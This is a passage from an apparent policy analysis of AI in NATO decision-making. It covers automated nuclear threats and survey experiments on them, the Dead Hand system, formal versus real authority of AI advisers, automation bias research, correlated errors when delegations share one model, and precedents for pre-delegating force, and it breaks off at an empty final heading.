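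These benefits matter to the NPG as well as to the president. An earlier warning would leave more time to consult 31 governments. A planning tool could show a minister from a small country what a proposed strike might do, so that country's approval would be better informed. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, support some uses of AI in nuclear deterrence but want a human always involved in choosing targets and using weapons.

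For now, the Pentagon seems to be putting most of its AI effort into areas other than nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for intelligence, planning and office work, though work on protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack continued. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, was more worried. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, it warned that AI was being integrated into these systems without the necessary safeguards, and called for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems.

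Both could be right, because a programme can be a low priority for a large department and still move faster than its safety reviews. The Pentagon's ordinary planning tools could also affect a nuclear decision without being part of a nuclear system, because a president deciding how to respond to the attack on the air base would want to know how the conventional war was going.

### The case against

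Real nuclear attacks are so rare that engineers have to train a system on substitute data, and their choice of data can reflect their own fears. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Most of the data its operators supplied supported their belief in American aggression. According to the American review that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, the result contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

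Michaels notes that earlier in 1983 the KGB had told its officers abroad to watch for signs that NATO was consulting about nuclear weapons, because it expected such consultations to precede an attack. NATO's effort to give its members a say could therefore have looked to Moscow like preparation for war. A modern Russian warning system might treat a burst of messages between NATO capitals the same way, and an AI that sped up consultation would make the burst more sudden.

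People have sometimes corrected a machine's error. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not report it as an attack. A newer, better system might not have raised the alarm. But Petrov could act on his doubt because the procedure left the judgement to him.

An enemy could also attack the system itself. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which officers, officials and academics played leaders in a crisis. Some teams knew of a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system that they could exploit by cyberattack. Many did so, and in one scenario 11 to 21 percent of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Wargames cannot show how often real leaders would do the same, but these results suggest that a vulnerable command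 system gives an opponent a reason to act first.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* takes a more moderate view. The think tank worked on the paper with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, held a workshop and modelled several scenarios. It found that attacking with AI-enabled weapons does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear use, which depends more on the target, damage and casualties. However, the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for people to misjudge a situation. This is a useful correction to the idea that any AI in a war makes nuclear use more likely, although a workshop can only show what its participants expect.

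The case for AI seems stronger where people can check its work in advance, such as finding software flaws or comparing routes in peacetime, than where leaders would have to accept a warning within minutes.

### Would an automatic threat be more believable?

One argument for automation is that removing human control might make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, since carrying it out would probably bring disaster on the country that made it. A leader might be bluffing or might back down, but a machine programmed to launch when a condition is met would do so without a further human decision.

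The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of contest to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz apply the idea to nuclear weapons. Leaders could limit their own ability to back down by handing the launch to a computer, which would give the opponent more reason to do so.

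The Soviet Union built something close to this, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once officials turned it on, sensors monitored radiation, tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

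A person still made the final decision, so Perimeter might even satisfy a promise to keep "human control" over nuclear use. But the machine decided that the political leaders no longer had authority and chose who would replace them. For an alliance that promises political control, that would be an extremely important decision.

### Three experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument on British respondents, using a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin then warned NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces there or send strike aircraft against them. In the first version of the scenario, his warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In the others, he threatened to launch at least one at Britain or other European countries, either by his own decision or through an AI system that would respond automatically. Respondents were told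 that Western intelligence had confirmed the order.

The researchers asked respondents how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, which measures the threat's credibility. They also asked whether respondents would support ignoring the warning, which measures the threat's effectiveness. A threat can be effective even if people consider it unlikely to be carried out, because they can still back down if the possible harm is large enough.

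In September 2023, 800 members of the public read the vague warning, and then about half read each explicit version. The share who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for ignoring the warning fell from 54 to 45 percent.

Automation strengthened the effect. People put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would, and the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. When a computer would decide, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent when he would decide himself.

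The description of the automatic system said that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the contrast. In February 2024, the researchers repeated the experiment without that statement, on about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automatic threat more credible, but its greater effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

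Their third experiment, in October 2024, used 117 members of the British parliament, who read all three versions.

| Members of parliament | Vague warning | Putin decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of an accident | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

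The politicians did not find the automatic threat significantly more credible than the human one, or significantly more likely to cause an accident. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer would decide whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates because the system was unfamiliar, or thought an automatic launch would give them a better excuse for backing down.

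The results for politicians matter more than those for the public, since politicians would have to respond to a real threat. Their results only partly support the argument. If automation works by making threats more believable, the members of parliament should have found the automated threat more believable, but they didn't. The difference in their willingness to back down could still be real, but it is modest and needs another explanation.

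Respondents in the experiments also knew that the automated system was on, which gave automation an advantage it might not have in a crisis. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the system was on without revealing how to disable it, and the enemy might still suspect a hidden off switch. Each politician answered alone, whereas NATO's members would consult one another before deciding whether to help Estonia. The researchers warn against building such systems. The public also favoured higher military spending after the explicit threats.

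### Why the threat conflicts with Allied control

An automatic threat is believable to the extent that nobody can stop it. Under NATO's political control, governments can stop a nuclear mission, including for reasons that appear only at the last moment. An automatic system would add less to NATO's credibility the more able the Allies are to cancel a launch, so the argument for automation is an extreme form of Majnemer's trade-off.

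The Allies could try to avoid it by pre-delegation, agreeing in the NPG that if Russia used a nuclear weapon against an Ally, NATO would answer with one. As with the rule for sending ships to damaged cables, they could then veto the rule but not the response. In the example of the air base, Italy might have accepted the rule years earlier but now have good reasons to refuse the strike, perhaps because the Russian weapon had exploded by accident or because Moscow was offering to withdraw. Letting Italy cancel the strike would weaken the threat, but not letting it do so would leave it without political control when it needed it.

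The bombs in Europe are poorly suited to automatic launch because crews have to load them onto aircraft and fly them to the target, and a host government can tell its crews to refuse. A fully automatic threat would probably need missiles under American or British national control, and those governments could build such a system without asking the NPG. The other members would share the danger of retaliation but have no vote on whether to switch the system on. The 2022 pledge rules out an automatic system for the three nuclear-armed Allies as long as they keep the pledge.

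## Could advice become the decision in practice?

A minister could approve every recommendation an AI system made without breaking any of these pledges. But anyone who wanted to change NATO's policy would then do better to influence the system than the minister.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it. The board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. At each level, people who could refuse a proposal accept it because those who made it know more.

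Their model has a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates the options and proposes one. In the Council, the governments would be the principal, an AI adviser would be the agent, and the options would be the possible responses to a broken cable. The governments also study the options. They learn exactly how good each one is with probability E, the adviser does so with probability e, and otherwise each learns nothing.

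If the governments are informed, they choose the response they like best, whatever the adviser proposes. If only the adviser is informed, they accept its proposal, because picking another option blindly could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The adviser's proposal therefore settles the matter with this probability:

(1 − E) × e

| | Well-informed governments | Poorly informed governments |
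|---|---|---|
| Governments' chance of being informed (E) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Adviser's chance of being informed (e) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Governments choose on their own knowledge | 80% | 20% |
| Adviser's proposal settles the matter | 12% | 76% |
| Nobody knows enough to act | 8% | 4% |

The governments have the same right to refuse in both cases, but the adviser's proposals settle the matter about six times as often in the second. Most of the increase comes from the governments being informed less often. If only the adviser had improved, from 0.6 to 0.95, its proposals would have settled 19 percent of matters. If only the governments' chance of being informed had fallen, from 0.8 to 0.2, the figure would have been 48 percent.

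A better adviser also gives governments less reason to study the options themselves. In the model, the benefit of becoming informed is (1 − αe)B, where B is how much the governments value their favourite response, and α is the share of that value they can expect from the adviser's favourite. If α is 0.9, raising e from 0.6 to 0.95 cuts the benefit from 0.46B to about 0.15B. Governments that respond sensibly will do less of their own analysis, which lowers E.

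Governments may not lose much by this if the adviser's goals match their own. With α at 0.9, they get on average 91 percent of the value of their favourite response in the first case and 88 percent in the second, before subtracting the effort they spend on their own study. With α at 0.5, they get 86 percent and 58 percent. Each of the 32 Allies would have its own α, so a system could serve one government very well and another badly even if both approved its proposals at the same rate.

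These numbers are only illustrations from a highly simplified model. It assumes that each side gets either all the information or none, that the two sides' chances of getting it are independent, and that the governments would rather accept the adviser's favourite than do nothing. The agent in the model is a person with private interests, such as a career. Software can also favour some answers over others because of its training and settings.

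The assumption that an informed adviser is never wrong fits AI worst. An AI system can present a mistake as a well-supported finding, and governments that accept its proposals because they cannot check them will accept the mistakes too.

### Where advice narrows the choice

Ambassadors can ask for a response that a system like PM-ADM has not listed, but staff would have to work it out from scratch, while the listed options already have costs and forecasts. An ambassador who preferred to quietly approach the government of the country where the ship is registered might find few colleagues willing to wait.

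The people who install the system have some control over that list. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls them integrators, because they fit an AI system into an organisation and mediate between its developers and users. They might decide how many options the screen shows and how much uncertainty it shows for each. Users tend to push them to simplify. Müller and colleagues cite American military planning systems from 2003, whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer method available. If busy ambassadors also asked for simplicity, an integrator who agreed might well remove the uncertainties they most needed to see.

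Integrators are also usually junior to the people they serve. Müller and colleagues warn that this can keep them quiet about faults, and that powerful users can overrule them or end their contracts. The one person who knows that the system handles a certain kind of report badly might therefore never tell the ambassador.

Delegations can argue with a bad recommendation more easily than they can spot an omission. If the system left out a report that the cable had already failed twice from wear, the paper would still look complete. Testing the system once would not remove this danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that models that advise commanders may drift over time in ways their operators cannot detect.

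Drafting gives a system another kind of influence, because under the silence procedure its text stands unless a government objects in time. Software would also make drafts faster to produce. Suppose a small delegation can spend 40 hours a week reading texts. If ten arrive, it has four hours for each, but if AI helps the staff produce 40, it has only one. The delegation keeps all its rights but is less likely to be well informed about each text. Aghion and Tirole describe the same effect in companies, where an overloaded superior loses effective control and endorses many proposals that are not the best available.

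Their model also covers the time left for checking. A principal who keeps investigating may find a better option, but loses some of the benefit of acting early. The shorter the period in which a decision is useful, the less investigation is worthwhile. If the period is short enough and the adviser's aims are close enough to the principal's, the best policy is to approve the proposal without checking it. A minister might therefore approve an AI's proposal unread even without placing too much trust in AI.

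### Do people trust machines too readily?

Automation bias makes matters worse, because people check a system's output less than they should. This leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by sending patrols after the wrong ship, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Fifteen years later, errors by the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The established practice had been to default to the system's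 automated settings.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting, now several years old. The researchers tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, four of which now belong to NATO. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

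How often people switched after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. People who had got every practice round wrong also switched more often after AI advice than those who had got every round right, at more than 25 percent of the time compared with 18 percent.

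These rates measure reliance, which was not always a mistake because some of the advice was right. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and many people have used AI a great deal since then. Still, the pattern is a little worrying for NATO. Many ministers and ambassadors have probably used chatbots enough to be comfortable with them without learning much about how they fail, which would put them near the middle of the scale.

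### Does expertise protect against it?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm matched its performance better. The researchers suggest that military education and practice with AI helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. Something other than training could explain the difference, because the cadets were volunteers from one American academy and took the test at least about two years after the comparison group.

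A study of doctors provides better evidence about experienced professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first did this alone, then again two weeks later when they were able to see an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a time limit for half the images.

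The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But wrong advice led them to abandon assessments they had made correctly on their own, at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

Researchers who study advice often measure how far it moves a person, as a fraction of the distance between that person's first estimate and the advice:

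weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An ambassador who put the chance of sabotage at 20 percent, saw an AI estimate of 60 percent and settled on 40 percent would have moved half of the way towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice on average, while family doctors using an AI to assess cancer risk moved 54 percent. In their own study, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

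One person can reasonably move halfway towards good, independent advice, but if everyone in a group does this with the same advice, their estimates converge. Suppose the ambassadors' estimates of the probability of sabotage range from 10 to 70 percent, and each moves halfway towards the AI's estimate of 60 percent. Their estimates now range from 35 to 65 percent. Half of their disagreement has gone, though they have learned only what one system calculated. The chair might reasonably conclude that the Allies were close to consensus.

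Some researchers doubt that professionals have much automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many participants in the nine studies were online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. When specialists did work similar to their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats automation bias as a continuing problem with new AI tools, but one whose size and persistence appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

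On balance, expertise and responsibility seem to reduce automation bias without removing it. Ambassadors have plenty of responsibility, but their expertise is in diplomacy, and the advice may concern ship movements or the financial effects of sanctions. They also have fewer chances to learn from mistakes than a pathologist, who can compare an estimate with the correct figure. Müller and colleagues point out that when a government goes to war on an AI's advice, nobody can find out what would have happened if it hadn't. Bad advice on such a question might therefore never damage the system's reputation.

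Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The Council might therefore be more likely to miss a mistake by a system that had advised it well for five years. Erskine and Miller also warn that people who defer to such systems stop exercising the judgement they would need to question them, so by then the staff might be less able to catch the mistake.

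### When every delegation uses the same model

Since one objection stops a text, a mistake gets through only if every delegation misses it. Suppose a draft on the broken cable names the wrong company as the ship's owner, and each of the 32 delegations has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing. The chance that all of them miss the error is 0.9^32, or about 3 percent, so review by all 32 is a good check even if each delegation reads rather carelessly.

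Suppose every delegation relies on the same model to examine the draft, and the model also has a 10 percent chance of finding the error. The delegations will all catch it or all miss it, so they will miss it 90 percent of the time. To match the 32 independent readers, the shared model would have to catch about 97 percent of errors.

Using a few different models offers limited protection. If the delegations divided evenly among four models whose errors were independent, the mistake would still go unnoticed about 66 percent of the time (0.9^4). That figure is optimistic, because models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text and would probably consult the same public records about the ship. If the model that checks the draft also wrote it, the check could be weaker still.

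Delegations are not fully independent now, because small ones often rely on larger ones to read the details. The present chance of a shared mistake is therefore higher than 3 percent, and AI would add to an existing weakness. Aghion and Tirole explain this weakness. When several principals share the benefit of a decision, each has less reason to investigate it and may leave the work to the others. But if their aims conflict, each may want to investigate for itself, and a veto may become more likely. By this reasoning, the Council's checks would be weakest on texts that nobody expected to be controversial.

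### How governments could keep their own judgement

Rival assessments are the most direct remedy. Erskine and Miller expect different parts of a government to build their own AI systems and give leaders competing advice, as the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community might well do. They see this as another difficulty for a president in a nuclear crisis. In the Council, however, it could help, because an Ally whose own system produced a different assessment from NATO's would have a reason to ask questions before the deadline. But only some Allies can afford such a system, and a minister who receives two conflicting assessments may believe the more convenient one.

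NATO could also attach a dissenting analysis to each AI recommendation. A small team that had not seen the system's answer would study the same crisis and make the best case for a different response. The staff could also list the options they had discarded and why. A language model could write the dissent in seconds, but it might repeat the first system's errors if it used the same data. People or a separately built system should therefore do at least part of the work.

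People rely less on an AI if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether language models rely too much on other software. An official could write down what the government wanted from a cable policy before opening the draft. This would take a few minutes, and a later reader could see how far the draft had changed the official's view.

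Explanations help less reliably. According to the same summary, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. PM-ADM's traceable facts could help an official confirm who owned the ship. A fluent explanation of why a foreign government had probably ordered the damage would be much harder to check, and might only make the official more confident.

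Training would help staff more than ministers, who have little time for it and may leave office within a year or two. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training for integrators, clear documentation, and regular discussions between integrators and users. Ministers and ambassadors could at least practise with the system in exercises with planted errors, so that they see it fail before they depend on it.

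One objection is that human staff already do all of this. The International Staff choose which options to develop, leave things out and write texts that pass under the silence procedure, yet few people think they run NATO. Even without AI, ministers' chance of being informed may be closer to 0.2 than to 0.8 on most of the alliance's decisions. Software could raise that chance. A delegation of six could use its own tool to compare a draft with every earlier text on cables and find the sentence that had changed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would raise E, the chance of being informed, and the government would gain real authority.

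The objection is largely right about the mechanism, but a single AI system would differ from the International Staff. Officials from many countries make different mistakes and sometimes catch one another's, whereas a fault in a shared system could affect every paper it helped to write. An ambassador who wants to know who asked for a certain sentence can also question an official, and often knows the official well enough to judge the answer. The reasons a model gives for including a sentence are a less reliable guide to why it is there.

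NATO could measure how much real authority its advisers had. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, while allowing for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Committees could record how often they changed or rejected a text that AI had drafted. A low figure could mean that the drafts were good or that committees were accepting bad ones, and exercises with planted errors would help to distinguish the two. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom people lobby. If governments started arguing harder about a system's settings than about the texts it produced, they would probably have noticed that the system was in effect making the decisions.

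## Could the need for speed lead Allies to delegate?

Governments that came to rely on an AI adviser could lose control gradually, perhaps without noticing. They could also hand it over openly, by agreeing that some responses should start without anyone asking them first. The usual reason for doing so is speed, and the argument has three steps:

1. Some attacks leave less time than 32 governments need to consult one another.
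2. AI will shorten that time, because an adversary that uses it can find targets and strike faster.
3. Allies that want a response in time must therefore authorise it beforehand, and software can check whether the agreed conditions have arisen faster than an officer can.

### The case for speed

Missiles leave governments little time to decide. Rutte told the NATO Parliamentary Assembly on 23 November 2026 that Russian missiles could reach Lisbon, Rome or The Hague only minutes later than Tallinn or Warsaw, according to IBTimes UK's *Putin Could Be in Rotterdam Before We Decide*. Adevărul's *Șeful NATO* reported that two Russian cruise missiles and a drone had entered Polish airspace three days earlier. JAPCC's *Sense, Make Sense, Act* concludes that an air battle leaves no time for political approval, so governments have to adapt their rules and give approval in advance.

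Admiral Vandier of Allied Command Transformation has made a broader case for speed. At a Paris summit in February 2025, he said that AI brings "a huge acceleration of the speed of decision", with analysis that once took hours or days now taking seconds, according to Defense News. In an April 2026 essay, he wrote that AI "condemns" slow organisations with too many procedures, as El Español's *La historia no espera* (2026) reported. That November he told reporters in Brussels that it was 100 percent certain NATO would lose the war if "we slow everything down" (Boursorama's report, in translation).

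None of these remarks was about the Council's procedure. The essay's complaints are about weapons purchases that take 10 to 15 years, closed computer systems, and security approvals suited to a slower threat. The November warning was about how quickly NATO develops and adopts AI. In Paris, Vandier also said that AI would mean faster and better human decisions, at least in theory, not fewer of them. NATO could do everything he asks and still leave every political decision to the governments.

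Scale AI, which would profit if NATO accepted the argument, makes a more detailed version of it in *The Agentic Coalition* (2026). The paper imagines a crisis in Narva, an Estonian border town with a large ethnic-Russian population. Russia would not have to win a long war if it could act faster than NATO in the first 72 hours, seize some ground and dare the Allies to take it back. Sabotage and disinformation would keep the Allies arguing about what had happened. The company proposes AI agents that watch for threats and continually revise military plans, which can take up to two years to write by hand. The paper does not measure how long NATO's decisions take or how much time the agents would save, and it leaves the operational evidence to later papers.

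Even so, Scale AI proposes less authority for its agents than its argument might suggest. In the near term, they would act alone only on urgent decisions that people could reverse, such as redirecting a surveillance aircraft. A person would have to authorise anything escalatory and any use of force. For a NATO mission such as policing the airspace of the Baltic states, the company would limit agents to recommendations, because national laws differ and commanders need consensus before they act. Scale AI has reasons to sound cautious because it sells to cautious governments, but it has not proposed letting its product make the Council's decisions.

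### Where does the time go?

The Council has acted well within 72 hours before. As Michel points out in the FOI memo, the Allies took less than 24 hours to invoke Article 5 for the first time after the attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001. The invocation was provisional until Washington showed that the attack had come from abroad, which it did by 2 October. On 4 October, the Council agreed to eight kinds of help the United States had requested, including radar aircraft to help patrol American airspace.

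This was an easy case in some ways. Nobody doubted that an attack had happened, the victim was the strongest Ally, and the first decision did not oblige anyone to send forces. In Narva, governments might disagree about whether an armed attack had happened. Because the procedure would be the same, the difference in speed would come from what governments believed and wanted. Michel quotes two NATO specialists who in 2010 likewise blamed the alliance's slowness mainly on political disagreement and underinvestment. The 2003 dispute over Türkiye supports their view.

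Some delay comes from poor coordination rather than from analysis or disagreement. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise in which teams from NATO countries had difficulty coordinating across time zones as they responded to simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks. One observer said that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Software could translate messages and show who had not yet replied, but officials would still have to involve the other ministries.

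Suppose that, after an attack on several undersea cables, the Council needs 18 hours for analysis, 6 for coordination and 6 to settle disagreements, for a total of 30 hours. If AI cuts the analysis time by 90 percent and the coordination time by half, the total falls to about 11 hours. If the governments instead take six days to settle their disagreements, the same software would reduce the total only from seven days to a little over six.

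Neither improvement would help against a missile that lands within minutes. Even governments that fully agreed would act too late unless they had settled on a response beforehand. In the seven-day case, the Council has time to act but its members disagree. An automatic response would be faster only because they could no longer object.

Rutte said in his speech that Europeans might need "two or three weeks" to agree who would do what if Russia attacked, by which time Putin could be in Rotterdam. According to IBTimes UK, he was describing what would happen if Europe created a separate army alongside its national forces. He was defending NATO's existing command structure, not estimating how long the Council takes to decide.

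### What have Allies already delegated?

NATO responds to airspace violations without waiting for the Council to meet. On Friday 19 September 2025, three armed Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace, and NATO responded that day. The Council consulted under Article 4 the following Tuesday. In March 2026, NATO intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles over Türkiye on four occasions, according to the Turkish defence ministry (cited in DroneXL, 2026). Ambassadors could hardly have debated each shot while the missile was in flight, so commanders must have been acting on authority that governments had already given them.

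That authority comes from rules of engagement, which the Allies agree by consensus and SACEUR applies. For intruding aircraft, the rules start with radio warnings, followed by visual signals, an escort and, normally as a last resort, force. Governments have also put conditions on their own forces. In September 2025, a senior military official told Defense One (2025) that some countries had legal limits and others needed political approval.

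At the Ankara summit in July 2026, the Allies agreed to turn the Baltic air policing mission, flown since 2004, into an air defence mission. Its forces will be able to destroy objects that threaten the Baltic states' airspace, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* explains that SACEUR holds the authority to open fire and delegates it to the pilot through an operations centre in Germany. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said there were "no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button".

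Allies had already shot down a drone over Estonia under the old rules in May 2026, two months before the summit, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Minister Pevkur and NATO’s DSACEUR discussed strengthening deterrence and air defence* (2026). The Ankara decision therefore seems to have widened and simplified an existing authority.

Governments had debated these restrictions since at least October 2025, according to DroneXL, which cites Politico. They took about nine months to agree on a rule that a pilot can apply in seconds. Pre-delegation saves time because governments settle their disagreements in advance, when nobody is under attack.

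A second kind of delegation covers moving forces rather than using them. Michel thought that the powers he expected SACEUR to gain, together with the regional defence plans that NATO adopted in 2023, would do much to correct the delays of 2003. Governments later discussed a similar change, at least for air defence. NV's *NATO mulls elevating command authority to shoot down drones* reported in June 2026, also citing Politico, that a proposal for Ankara would let the commander shift weapons between countries and set alert levels more freely. General Alexus Grynkewich, the current SACEUR, had told the US Senate in March that NATO was reshaping its plans against drones and missiles, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

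The third precedent is the 1965 arrangement for the nuclear air-defence weapons then based in Canada. Majnemer recounts that the American and Canadian governments listed the emergencies in which the commander of NORAD, their joint air defence command, could bypass Canadian approval.

| Delegated authority | Who set the conditions | Who judges that they are met | Who can withdraw the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
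| Opening fire in Baltic air defence, 2026 | The Allies, by consensus | SACEUR's chain of command, down to the pilot | Probably the Allies together; each can also withdraw its own aircraft |
| Moving forces under the 2023 plans, as Michel expected | The Allies, by consensus | SACEUR | Probably the Council, which keeps the decision to use the forces |
| Using nuclear air defences without Canada's approval, 1965 | The United States and Canada | NORAD's commander | Unclear; the weapons left Canada in 1984 |

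The last column is the least certain because NATO keeps its rules of engagement confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether one government could suspend the Baltic authority for everyone or would need the other 31 to agree.

In all three cases, a person judges whether the conditions are met. Pilots authorised to destroy threatening drones must still decide whether a particular drone is a threat. If it were a Ukrainian drone that had strayed over empty forest, they could let it crash. The precedents show that Allies will delegate the approval of individual actions, but they have delegated it to officers who can recognise when a rule does not suit the situation.

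### Would a looser consensus rule be enough?

Allies could also speed up the Council by letting some decisions pass despite an objection. *As NATO grows, it needs new ways to expedite its decisions* (Straus, 2023) proposes that the Council either ignore one or two objectors or hold a weighted vote requiring a large majority. The Council would use either method only after a government had broken silence. Straus expects objectors would then compromise sooner, before they lost their bargaining power.

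He would apply this even to Article 5. He reasons that each Ally would still choose how to help, and that failing to decide promptly could be the worst disaster of all. But according to Dial, a group of experts who advised the Secretary General in 2010 wanted to keep consensus for Article 5, budgets, new missions and new members. On less important questions, they wanted to look for ways to register concern without a veto.

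Dial's own proposal would speed up preparation. If at least ten Allies were interested in a security problem, the Secretary General could form a committee of countries willing to contribute and have SACEUR plan an operation for them. To discourage governments from joining only to obstruct the work, a latecomer would have to offer at least half its usual share of troops. To join an operation of 10,000 troops late, France would have to offer about 320.

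Michel considers a similar committee, but in his version the whole Council would have to approve the operation before the contributors ran it from day to day. He warns that the other Allies might not want to keep paying for shared equipment that the operation used, and that governments might find it easier to avoid demanding missions. He is more sceptical of majority voting. Small Allies would reject votes weighted by population, and Allies other than the United States would probably never accept a formula that guaranteed it could not be outvoted. Any change to the consensus rule would itself need consensus.

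In 2016 the NATO Defense College published Loren Traugutt's defence of the consensus rule. Traugutt argues that consensus makes the alliance credible and keeps it from stumbling into political fiascos, so the delay is partly a benefit. The argument is persuasive for an operation that NATO could choose not to start, but much less so for responding to a missile already on its way.

These proposals would reduce delays caused by disagreement, which AI cannot do, but governments have been reluctant to adopt them. A committee of the countries contributing to an operation could still make it easier to delegate to software. If ten countries ran an operation, an automatic system might need approval from ten governments instead of 32. Scale AI recommends starting with small groups of this kind because the whole alliance has been slow to agree on common systems.

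### What would formal delegation require?

If the Allies wanted software to start a response without a person approving it each time, they would first need to give it a narrow task that officials could describe completely. "Destroy a ballistic missile that is heading for this city" might qualify, but "defend Estonia" would not, because the system would have to decide what counts as an attack and how much force is justified.

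Allies would also have to agree on a trigger. The Atlantic Council's 2026 paper on AI warfare recommends that NATO define its escalation thresholds and response triggers, and delegate command authority in advance for situations with very little time. Commanders would receive this authority, and the recommendation does not mention giving it to machines.

Opponents would try to exploit any trigger they knew about. If NATO sent ships whenever two cables failed within a day, a saboteur could cut one cable a day. They might also set off the trigger deliberately, for example to draw ships away from another coast. Keeping the trigger secret would make this harder, but would also prevent most parliaments from examining it. The same Atlantic Council paper warns that as AI systems become more complex, people will find it harder to tell foreign interference from an ordinary malfunction.

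Before trusting the system, the Allies would need to test the whole process, from the first sensor reading to the response. Scale AI recommends testing with false, missing and manipulated data to find out where a system stops being reliable. Air forces can do much of this with practice targets and recordings of real flights, but there is no equivalent for a political crisis.

Each participating country would need authority under its own law, and NATO cannot waive that requirement. Political promises could also be an obstacle. Defense News reported that 25 countries pledged at the Paris summit in 2025 not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. A signatory might accept automatic fire at a missile, which carries no crew, but refuse it against aircraft.

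Governments would want to be able to take the authority back, and one way to allow this would be an expiry date. If the authority lapsed every six months unless the Council renewed it, any Ally could end it by objecting to the renewal, but no single Ally could cancel it in the middle of an attack. The safeguard would be weak if the renewal went through a silence procedure and nobody read the text. Operators would also need a way to stop a malfunctioning system immediately.

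Even with all of this in place, governments would probably not delegate until an adversary made the existing arrangement look inadequate. Before the Ankara decision, they had seen Russian drones over Poland and Iranian missiles over Türkiye, and the missiles added to the urgency of the debate. The intrusion into Poland in November 2026 may have a similar effect. Rutte responded by promising that SACEUR would look for weaknesses in NATO's defences, according to Adevărul. Such incidents make governments more willing to delegate, but they do not make the software more reliable, and they could lead governments to accept a system before anyone has tested it properly.

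### Which decisions could meet these conditions?

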